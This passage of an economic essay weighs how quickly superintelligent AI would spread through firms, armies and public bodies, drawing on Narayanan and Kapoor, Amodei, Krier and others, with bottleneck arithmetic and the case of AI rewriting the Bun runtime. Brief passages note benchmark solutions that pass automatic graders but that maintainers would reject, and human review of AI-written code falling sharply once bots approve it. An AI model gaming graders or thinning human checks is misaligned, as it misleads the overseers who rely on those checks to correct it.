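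AI Futures Project also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of importance. It points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that one session with a chatbot could have given an official the formula for a country's tariffs. (Reports in 2025 suggested that American officials had done this, which the government denied.) This is a fair point about influence, but it doesn't show how soon AI would do most cognitive work, which depends on slow organisations as well as fast ones. If all firms were the same size, and a tenth of them did 90 percent of their cognitive work with AI while the others did none, the total would be only 9 percent.

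Aggressive adopters put pressure on others to keep up only where being slow hurts those others. An airline that pays twice as much as its rivals for customer service feels that pressure, but a court that takes two years to hear a case doesn't lose cases to a faster court.

### Laboratories, governments and armed forces

Most of AI Futures Project's case for AI's importance concerns AI laboratories, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. It accepts that industry would face more barriers, especially where adoption means building robots and refitting factories. It could therefore be right about the uses that matter most to its forecasts even if most offices were still years away from handing over their work to AI.

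AI laboratories face the fewest obstacles to adopting superintelligence. They are lightly regulated, they know how to use AI, and a laboratory that does its research faster can build the next model before its rivals do. They are also under heavy commercial pressure. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it paid too little attention to safety, and that he now admits his own company, Anthropic, struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. If rivalry can put pressure on a company with those origins, it can presumably do the same to others. AI Futures Project expects laboratories with superintelligence to use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

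Armed forces have the most to lose by falling behind, because a country that adopts AI too late could lose a war, while a firm would lose money. Governments also keep their military systems secret, so rivals may each assume that the other is further ahead than it is. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI Futures Project's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, as centred on an arms race between the United States and China, with espionage and a build-up of weapons. That scenario is about what might happen, and there is less evidence about what armies do now. AI Futures Project points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. That is about a thousandth of the department's yearly budget, so it is better evidence of interest than of heavy use.

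Armies are also tested against their rivals less often than shops are. A shop owner can see every week whether customers prefer a competitor, but an army may go decades without fighting an equal opponent, and in that time it can keep slow procedures without suffering for it. Commanders also have a military reason for caution, because a system that fails or that an enemy deceives could be worse than no system. A war or a serious scare would probably speed up adoption more than years of peacetime competition.

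### New firms in place of old ones

Competition can spread AI even if existing firms never change. If an established insurer refuses to adopt AI, a new one built around it could sell cheaper policies and take the older firm's customers.

Such replacements have usually taken years. Netflix began renting DVDs by post in 1998, and Blockbuster, the largest American chain of video shops, filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Amazon opened its online bookshop in 1995, and the bookseller Borders went bankrupt in 2011. Uber was faster. It started carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010, and the city's largest taxi company filed for bankruptcy in early 2016. These cases are famous because the newcomer won. Many newcomers fail, and many old firms survive by copying or buying new rivals.

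How long this takes depends mainly on how fast the newcomer can grow. A firm that starts with 0.1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year needs nine years to reach half of it. At tenfold growth a year, it would need less than three. Firms staffed by AI could grow unusually fast because they wouldn't have to recruit or train people. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, although Amodei guessed that the growth would begin to level off in 2026. But Anthropic was mostly selling something that customers did not already buy elsewhere. A new insurer would have to win customers from other insurers, and many of those customers think about their insurer once a year at most. It would also have to raise more capital as it took on more policies.

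So new firms threaten firms that refuse to change, but probably more slowly than an existing rival that cuts its prices. New firms would matter most in businesses such as translation or bookkeeping, where customers can switch easily and a newcomer needs little capital.

### Who inside the firm gains

The people who decide whether a firm adopts AI may lose by it. The payback sums leave this out because they treat the firm as a single person who keeps all of the savings. Suppose that a manager runs a department of twenty such posts. Replacing them would save the firm $1.8 million a year, but she would no longer have a department to run and might lose her own job. She can delay without refusing by asking for another pilot study or reporting that the work is unusually complicated, and her superiors may know too little about the work to disagree.

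Law firms that charge by the hour have a similar problem. If AI cuts a five-hour job to one hour, the firm loses four hours of fees unless it changes how it charges. Its partners would have little reason to adopt AI quickly until clients objected to paying for five hours.

Owners could counter this by offering the manager a tenth of the first year's savings, which would be $180,000, or by promising her a job running the new system. Investors could also buy a slow firm, replace its managers and keep the savings. These remedies work best when a few owners watch the firm closely, as in a family business or a firm owned by a private equity fund. They work less well in a large company with thousands of shareholders, where the directors may themselves want to avoid difficult changes.

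Amodei's account of selling AI suggests that the prospect of profit isn't enough by itself to make firms adopt it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that when Patel argued that hiring people is much more trouble than starting an AI, Amodei replied that selling AI still takes a lot of work. He is describing AI well short of superintelligence, and customers may be right to hesitate about it. But a manager who is protecting her department would still have a reason to resist a better product, even though her resistance would cost the firm more.

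### Where there is little competition

A monopoly would save as much as a competitive firm by replacing a worker with AI, and might keep more of the savings, since no rival would force it to cut its prices. But it could put off the change for ten years and stay in business. If a regulator sets its prices, as with many water companies, it may have to pass the savings on to customers at the next review, which gives it less reason to make them.

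Public bodies face even less of this pressure. A tax office has no competitor, and if it saves $10 million, the finance ministry may cut its budget by that amount. Its staff are voters and often belong to strong unions. A shortage of money could still push it towards AI, particularly if taxpayers noticed private firms offering the same kind of service at a fraction of the cost. That pressure works through elections and budgets, so it is likely to take years.

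## The argument that organisations and institutions would keep adoption slow

Private firms may not change much faster than a tax office, even under pressure from rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's effects will take decades because every stage between a new AI method and a reorganised workplace has its own speed limit, and most of these limits don't come from the AI itself.

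They write that their argument "is applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". However, they reject the usual idea of superintelligence because they think human abilities come mostly from learning and tools, so a modern person would look superintelligent to someone from the distant past. They regard AI as one more tool and see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who work with it. A reader can disagree with this view and still accept their argument about organisations.

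### Limits at each stage

To turn an AI method into a product, a developer has to find out what goes wrong when people use it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours because it could play against itself and lose any number of games without harming anyone. An AI that runs a pharmacy can't learn that way because its mistakes could harm patients, so its developer has to release it cautiously, study its mistakes and correct them before more pharmacies can use it.

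Caution matters most where a mistake could ruin someone's life. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical formulas that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because a complex model's behaviour is hard to foresee fully. Another possible reason is that complex models predict such behaviour hardly any better, in which case a court loses little by keeping its old formula.

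Firms also depend on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that Patel stressed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will have to learn it separately in each sector and, for complex work, perhaps in each firm. Even firms willing to share what their AI learned might not be allowed to, for instance in health care.

But firms could learn at the same time, so the need for each one to learn separately would not necessarily slow the whole economy. If 10,000 accounting firms each needed 18 months and all started in the same week, they would all finish 18 months later. There are too few human consultants to help that many firms at once, but AI consultants could do it. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to expect a delay of a year or two once a firm has started, but it could explain a delay of decades only if many firms started very late.

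Some of the knowledge that AI would need doesn't exist yet. To find out whether a drug works or a tax cut creates jobs, somebody has to try it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Trials would delay cures but would hardly delay the adoption of AI, because a drug company could hand all its chemistry to AI this year and still wait until the late 2030s for its first new medicine.

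Other changes require many organisations to move together. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. It gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. An airline can't solve this by buying better software for itself, because airports, other airlines, controllers and the government all have to agree on a new system and on who pays for it. The need for agreement is a bigger problem for the fast view than tacit knowledge is.

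### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a tool that failed in real use is a model meant to warn doctors that a patient was developing sepsis. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold it to hospitals. The model seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts.

The fault lay partly in the data. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Suppose a patient starts to deteriorate at 8 a.m., and at noon a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics. When the developer tests the model on old records, the prescription is there, so the model labels the case correctly. On a real ward, a useful warning has to come at 9 or 10 a.m., before any prescription, and the model misses the case. Statisticians call this leakage,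 because information from after the event has leaked into data that should come only from before it.

A superintelligence would be unlikely to make this mistake, which a careful statistician could have caught by asking when the hospital recorded each item. But doctors would still want to see the new tool work on their own patients. If it caught 90 percent of cases, they would need about 140 cases to measure that to within 5 percentage points. That would take about eleven months at a hospital with three cases a week, and about fourteen weeks at one with ten. Many hospitals could run such trials at once, so this caution would add months to adoption, or a year or two if hospitals insisted on several rounds.

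The episode also counts against the idea that institutions are too cautious to adopt AI quickly. Hospitals were already using the tool when its poor results came to light, so they had adopted it too soon. The false alerts may have made them slower to buy the next tool.

### Two decades of self-driving cars

Better software let self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor the cars took over two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on their essay, likewise traces 20 years of development at Waymo, Google's sister company. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay: developers have to wait for the data, and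 people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has bugs.

One reply is that self-driving cars took two decades because their software learned badly. A teenager can learn to drive in well under a hundred hours, and a superintelligence would presumably need no more practice than that. The delay may only show how weak the AI was.

Fast learning wouldn't remove the need for proof, however. About one person dies for every 80 million miles that Americans drive. If a robot car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver, the chance that it covers m miles without a death is

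e^(−m / 80 million)

which falls to 5 percent at about 240 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would therefore need about 240 million miles without a death, however quickly the software had learned. A thousand cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take nearly five years. Ten thousand cars would take less than six months, but by then the public would have had to accept ten thousand unproven cars.

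Regulators could accept less evidence than 240 million miles of driving. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured sooner, and teenagers get a licence after a short driving test. But examiners know from long experience how teenagers who pass the test go on to drive, and they have no such experience with a new kind of driver. So better AI would probably have saved most of the years that developers spent teaching cars to drive, but a smaller share of the years they spent showing that the cars were safe.

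The same industry offers some evidence against the claim that rivalry forces firms to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo expanded conservatively and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, and was about to shut down by the time of their essay. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to success, which would mean that a firm can lose out to its competitors by moving too early as well as too late. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo's parent company was rich enough to let it wait. The lesson may also apply less to industries such as insurance, where mistakes usually don't make the news as car crashes do.

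### Long transitions and slow sectors

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, made this argument in 2024 by pointing to how long earlier technological transitions took. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, but steam didn't overtake water power in British industry until about 1830. Factories also took decades to benefit much from electric motors.

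However, much of the delay with steam came from the engines. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it was hardly worth using away from a mine, and inventors needed decades to improve it. A superintelligence would be very capable from the day it arrived, so the fair comparison is with the years buyers took after a good engine was on sale, which were only part of the transition.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2025 that the sectors that adopt AI slowly will come to make up more of the economy. Suppose people spend $50 on services that adopt AI quickly, such as translation and bookkeeping, and $50 on services that adopt it slowly, such as hospitals and schools. If AI cuts the price of the fast services by 90 percent and people buy the same amount of everything, they spend $5 on the fast services and $50 on the slow ones. The slow services' share of spending rises from 50 to 91 percent.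 Even if people bought three times as much translation and bookkeeping, the slow services would make up 77 percent of spending.

Further progress in the fast services would then matter less. If people bought the same amounts as before, the first price cut saved them $45 out of $100. A second cut of 90 percent would save them only $4.50 out of $55. AI could therefore take over translation completely and still leave most of the economy largely unchanged.

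Cowen makes a stronger case that the holdouts would matter a lot than that they would hold out for long. The more people spend on hospitals and schools, the more they would save by reforming them. Voters who had seen the price of legal advice fall by 90% might also be less patient with hospital bills that hadn't changed.

### Slow adoption as a brake on capability

Slow adoption might also delay superintelligence itself. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against the idea that an AI company could automate its own research, let AI improve itself inside a data centre, and soon have a system superhuman at everything.

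Reed starts from the observation that AI gets good at what it can practise. It is much better at coding than at most other jobs because code is text, and there is a huge amount of it to learn from. For most jobs, the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it. He compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He doesn't think more efficient learning would solve this, because many tasks have no relevant data to learn from.

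He also doubts that the AI could create the missing data by simulation. It would need a test to tell whether it was improving at, say, running a company, and it might get better only at the test. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed reports that this already happens on SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, where the people who maintain the software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues, in a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that customers reveal what they want by choosing between real products, so the information doesn't exist until the products are on sale.

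Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields other than coding will have to wait until firms across the economy have used weaker AI. He admits that part of this is a guess, and he may underestimate how well skills carry over from one field to another. He doubts that AI could develop a good general method of learning without a wide range of real problems, which evolution had. But people can learn tasks that played no part in human evolution, such as negotiating a bank loan.

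AI companies can also buy training exercises for their models to practise on. Reed describes a supplier, Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building an exercise to correct a single fault in a model. At that rate, correcting 100,000 faults would take 2,000 engineers about a year. AI could do it sooner if it could build the exercises and judge whether they were realistic. Reed's argument depends on AI being unable to judge that from inside a data centre.

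Reed's argument gives little support to the claim that adoption of superintelligence would be slow. If he is right, superintelligence would arrive later, but people would probably adopt it faster once it did. Its developer could build it only after weaker models had worked in thousands of firms, and by then those firms would have connected their records and changed many of their procedures. Reed also suggests that AI companies might take over one industry after another to get the data they need, in which case they wouldn't have to wait for reluctant managers.

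### The later defence

AI Futures Project, which has criticised Narayanan and Kapoor's position, sees recursive self-improvement, or AI building ever better versions of itself, as central to the dispute. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. They also dispute that doctors have rushed to rely on AI, citing an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

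The guide cites the work of AI companies as evidence for its view. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them integrate its models, which suggests that it doesn't expect better models to remove every obstacle. People who expect fast adoption could cite the same engineers, because they agree that integration takes skilled labour but expect superintelligence to supply it.

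In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan added evidence about reliability, the concern he says people cite most. An agent with a 70 percent success rate might always succeed at seven kinds of task out of ten and always fail at the rest, or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at everything. A firm could safely give the first agent those seven kinds of task, but it could hardly trust the second with anything important. The benchmarks his team examined give both agents the same score. The team measured how consistent agents were, how well they coped with small changes, whether they could tell when they had failed, and whether people could undo the damage. Across models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

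This helps to explain why firms hesitate now. But reliability is a property of the AI, and an AI that failed unpredictably three times in ten would not outperform the best humans at their work. If much of today's delay comes from poor reliability, superintelligence would remove much of that delay.

Narayanan also divides cognitive work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering it. Delivery includes checking the result and answering for it. In software engineering, he puts each part at about a third of the work. AI mainly speeds up the doing. Even if that took no time, a 30-hour job would still take 20 hours. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Mounk asks why AI couldn't learn to do the rest as well, and whether companies built around AI from the start might need much less human judgement. Narayanan acknowledges that he and many of his critics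 disagree about this.

In the keynote, he says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, and he wants policy to prevent it. The guide describes the normal-technology view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". That makes the view harder to test. If governments take his advice and adoption is slow, the advice will be part of the reason. If they ignore it, adoption could be much faster even if he is right about how organisations learn.

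Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their conclusion. *At a glance*, their list of their writing up to August 2026, still includes among their foundational essays one from May 2025 that denies that any threshold of capability will have sudden effects. But they have become more careful about self-improvement. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan said he did not expect it to be an exception to the usual patterns. A footnote in the guide concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement.

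The 2026 wording is weaker than the original essay's claim. An argument that holds however fast AI methods improve shouldn't need an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself. Narayanan may think the exception is very unlikely, since he also said in the keynote that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. But superintelligence is a case where, by his own account, the framework might no longer apply.

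### If superintelligence existed

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the question. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised far more in donations than professional canvassers did. This is some evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it. Participants gave away part of a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily.

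If superintelligence existed, it would remove the obstacles caused by poor work. It could find leaks in medical data, learn a firm's unwritten habits by asking the staff, and write the software that connects old systems to new ones. Narayanan treats unreliable agents as a major barrier in 2026, but that barrier would be gone.

Superintelligent AI could do less to shorten the time people need to watch a system before they trust it. But the sepsis example suggests that this would take months in a hospital, and the driving example suggests anything from months to years, depending on how many unproven cars a city will accept. These delays would be shorter if buyers accepted tests on past cases, and most office work carries less risk than hospital care or driving. The delays would add up to decades only if each industry waited for another to finish before starting.

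Laws and collective agreements would be the hardest obstacles to remove. Better AI wouldn't give anyone the authority to replace an air traffic control system or change who may sign a prescription. But a firm can use AI for bookkeeping, translation or market research without a change in the law, so these obstacles would slow adoption in only some cognitive work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that human control can be fragile. They write that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, the person usually ends up approving them without scrutiny, or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. They expect audits and monitoring to work better, with regulation where market forces are too weak. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although people who expect fast adoption think rivalry would be especially strong there. So if superintelligence existed, Narayanan and Kapoor's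 case would be strongest where the law requires a human decision and rivals would gain no advantage by skipping it.

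## The view that adoption would be very fast but limited by human steps

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he thinks people in each firm will still need time to approve it, pay for it and explain it to one another. He summed up this view as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast" in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel.

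### What Amodei expects

The AI he has in mind is close to superintelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay from October 2024, describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argued that it would not change everything at once, because work requires more than intelligence. More pilots are little help to an air force that has run out of planes, and an economy with plenty of intelligence might still lack experimental data or people willing to change their habits. He expected AI to get around many of these limits, but only over time.

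In the interview, he said that start-ups adopt products like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before a large food seller does. The tool is very easy to set up, so a developer at a large company could in principle start using it as quickly as one at a start-up. But at the large company, the product has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and someone has to provide access for everyone. Senior managers have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Smaller jobs add to the delay. Someone may have to change a security permission, or replace an old program that checks code before release, which AI could do only if a person told it to.

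Amodei guesses that even a country of geniuses would not be "an infinitely compelling product", but that it might be compelling enough for sales already in the hundreds of billions of dollars to grow by a factor of 3 to 5 a year, or perhaps 10. If the ratio of AI work to human work also tripled every year, AI's share would rise from 10 to 90 percent in four years. If the ratio grew tenfold a year, it would take less than two years.

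AI sales are only a rough guide to how much work AI does, because they also depend on its price. If AI cost a tenth as much as human labor, $500 billion of sales would represent work that would cost $5 trillion if people did it.

Amodei was less sure about the delay between capability and revenue than about capability itself. He thought a country of geniuses might exist within one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later. He could imagine a delay of five years but doubted it would be that long. He noted that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote places 50 years after vaccination began. He expected most uses of AI to spread more easily than the polio vaccine.

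Anthropic benefits if investors and customers believe that adoption will be fast, so his growth forecast deserves some suspicion. His list of obstacles is more reliable, since he says he discusses them with customers every day and has little to gain from publicizing them. However, slow diffusion also gives Anthropic a convenient explanation for why its products have not yet had the effects it predicted.

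Amodei's spending is consistent with his doubts. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic has to commit to computing power before it knows how much customers will want. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A firm that was certain of instant adoption would take more risk. But his caution is only weak evidence about adoption, because he also attributed it to uncertainty about when the AI itself would be ready.

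### Patel's challenge

Patel told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the model can't do the job. He repeated his comparison with hiring a person.

Amodei replied that slow diffusion is real and doesn't come only from the limits of the models. But he conceded that some people use the word "diffusion" to dismiss AI, and that nobody yet had a country of geniuses. He also said that the models could not yet use a computer reliably enough, and that this was blocking deployment. Patel accepted that diffusion would cause "a slight slowdown". He suggested that his real disagreement was with people who think AI is already more or less AGI and that only diffusion is missing. Amodei said he was not one of them.

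They still disagreed about what would happen once a country of geniuses existed. Patel said that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use the geniuses, "They'll start their own company." He added that if clinical trials delayed their drugs, the geniuses could do AI research in the meantime. Amodei answered that trials would also become faster, though not infinitely fast, and returned to the danger of buying too much computing power too soon. He did not explain why new companies wouldn't bypass the slow ones.

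He may not think they would fail. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before the interview, he wrote that start-ups would help older firms adopt AI or, if that didn't work, might "simply disrupt the incumbents directly". He also wrote that slow diffusion would "merely buy us time", and predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. So his view is closer to Krueger's than the phrase "not infinitely fast" suggests.

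### What competition does not speed up

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on the obstacles. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he lists court cases, regulation, legal compliance, old computer systems, cultural adjustment and political opposition, and complains that people dismiss all of these with a remark about "competitive pressures".

This is a good objection to part of the argument from rivalry. A rival's success gives a firm a reason to start sooner, but it doesn't speed up steps outside the firm's control. An insurer that needs a court to decide whether an AI may reject claims will wait just as long with twenty competitors as with one. The objection is weaker for steps that the firm controls. Amodei told Patel that many large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing procedures because they found Claude Code so productive.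 Fear of rivals could presumably have the same effect.

Krier also doubts that AI could quickly avoid the obstacles by doing things in a new way. He argues that finding a way round a bottleneck is itself a deployment problem. He gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which got round the West's expensive research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but still needed years of trials, dealings with regulators and changes to institutions before they transformed the industry.

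He extends the point to an economy in which AI systems trade mostly with one another. Suppose someone asks an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease and mass-produce the cure. It pays a second AI to build a data centre, which pays a third to mine copper, and so on. Almost all of this activity could happen without a human buyer, yet the systems would still have to deal with property rights, power grids, regulators and people's judgements about acceptable risk.

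Krier argues mainly against the idea that the whole economy could change almost overnight. He expects very high growth but thinks the economy's ability to absorb AI will limit that growth for some time, "although not forever". He doesn't estimate how long any of the steps would take, so an accounting firm could hand over its bookkeeping to AI in six months without contradicting him. His argument applies much more to courts, factories and hospitals.

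### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Krier remarks that when a firm automates 95 percent of a process, the other 5 percent can limit its speed. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made a similar point about computers in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the parts that must run one after another eventually take up most of the time. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

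speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can accelerate, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If p is 95 percent, the whole process can become at most 20 times faster, however good the AI is.

A hypothetical company needs 24 months to introduce AI into its claims department. Technical work, such as connecting databases and testing the system, takes 14 months, and approval, retraining and reorganisation take the other 10. The technical share, p, is therefore 14/24, or about 58 percent. If AI does the technical work 20 times faster, that work takes 0.7 months and the whole rollout takes 10.7 months.

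| | Technical work (months) | Human steps (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI's help | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Technical work 20 times faster | 0.7 | 10 | 10.7 |
| Technical work 40 times faster | 0.35 | 10 | 10.35 |
| Technical work 20 times faster, human steps halved | 0.7 | 5 | 5.7 |

Doing the technical work 20 times faster makes the whole rollout only 2.2 times faster. Doubling the AI's speed again would save about ten days, while halving the time the human steps take would save five months. Once AI is very good at integration, a company that wants to adopt it sooner should therefore focus on shortening its own procedures.

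The same limit applies after the rollout, when people work with AI every day. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of decisions, some of which AI can't make without learning what the person wants. The person also has to check the results and correct mistakes. Under these assumptions, a task twice as long takes twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task's length. Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence that people will remain a bottleneck.

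But the model helps show which part of the human effort might remain. In one of Liang's simulations, a person spent 1.05 units of effort per decision when the AI could infer nothing about what she wanted, and 0.06 when it could infer 99 percent. Checking took 0.05 of those 0.06 units. A superintelligence would probably be very good at guessing what people want, so the human time it needed would depend mainly on how much they trusted it. Liang also notes that automatic tests could remove most of the checking in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a machine can verify the answer.

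### How much of the work is human

People can agree about how fast AI would do technical work and still disagree about how fast it would spread. In the next table, AI always does the technical work 20 times faster, and the only thing that changes is how many of the original 24 months were taken up by human steps.

| Human steps (months) | Human share of the original rollout | New total (months) |
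|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 42% | 10.7 |
| 20 | 83% | 20.2 |

The first row is close to Krueger's view, the second to Amodei's, and the last to Narayanan and Kapoor's. None of them uses these numbers, but each forecast implies a belief about how much of the delay comes from people.

A 24-month rollout would take only 24 months even if people did all of the work. To reach an estimate of decades, Narayanan and Kapoor have to count more than one firm's project. They can include the years before a firm decides to start, the time regulators need, and changes that many organizations must make together, such as a new air traffic control system. These are all human steps, and Amdahl's law applies to them in the same way. If a country needs ten years to agree on a new system and two to build it, faster building could cut the total from twelve years to just over ten.

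The law assumes that the human steps take as long as before, but they might take longer if AI creates more work for the people who approve things. AEI's *Are Humans the Greatest Bottleneck to AI Progress?* (2025), an opinion piece, says that American companies employ over 140,000 in-house lawyers and complains that the main role of many corporate staff is to say no. Suppose a legal department can review ten projects a month and AI helps the rest of the company to propose forty. After six months, 180 projects would be waiting, which is eighteen months of work for the department. Amodei similarly worries that AI could discover drugs faster than regulators can process them.

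### How the human steps could shrink

A company could let AI do some of the approving. For example, its security team might write rules for which permissions an AI may grant, and then review only the exceptions. If approval took three of the ten human months in the example, this might cut it to two weeks and shorten the whole rollout from 10.7 months to 8.2. But people would then check less of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that handed much of its code review to bots and automatic approval, after which the share of code changes that people reviewed in substance fell from 39 to 21 percent. A bank or a hospital may find that unacceptable.

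A company could also do some steps at the same time. If retraining takes four months and reorganisation takes three, doing both at once saves three months, although the company may train some people for jobs that then disappear. In the example, this and the faster approval would shorten the rollout to 5.2 months. Overlapping the human steps with the technical work would save very little more, because the technical work would take only three weeks.

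A drop-in worker could make retraining unnecessary, although the company may then have to negotiate redundancies, which could take just as long.

A company founded around AI would avoid most of these steps itself, but its customers might still have to go through them. If it sold claims processing to large insurers, each insurer's lawyers, security team and finance director would have to approve the contract, just as they would have to approve one with Anthropic. If it already had a licence and enough capital, it could grow much faster by selling car insurance directly to drivers, who can choose a policy in an evening without anyone else's approval.

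## What software development shows about AI speeding up its own adoption

Software development is currently the best test of whether AI can speed up its own adoption. AI is better at programming than at most other work, and programmers can usually try a new tool without a regulator's approval. Much of the work of integrating AI into other fields is also programming, so an AI that programs well is easier to install in those fields.

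Because software development has these advantages, a delay that appears there will probably appear in banks and hospitals too, but a success there may not carry over to them.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Old software holds many firms back because replacing it can take years, but AI recently rewrote one large program in 11 days. The program, Bun, runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised AI as it translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

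Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked the code for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning. The copies initially interfered with one another's work, so Sumner had to change their instructions.

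The translation took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and fixing the roughly 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on making the program pass its tests and tidying the code.

The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so AI was roughly 33 times faster. He also says Bun would never have spent that year, because the team couldn't have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. Faster, cheaper integration can therefore lead firms to start projects they would otherwise have put off forever, as well as shorten projects.

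Few projects are this easy to hand over to AI. Bun already had tests with more than a million checks, and they worked whatever language Bun was written in. Its original author was there to supervise and could approve the result himself. An insurer's thirty-year-old claims system, by contrast, may have few tests, and the people who wrote it may have retired. Even with Bun's tests, the new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team then fixed.

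Releasing the Rust version of Bun took longer than writing it. Sumner added it to Bun's main code on 14 May. Anthropic began using it in Claude Code in mid-June, and Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. On 8 July, eight weeks after the 11-day rewrite, other Bun users could still get the Rust version only as a preview.

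### What the share of AI-written code leaves out

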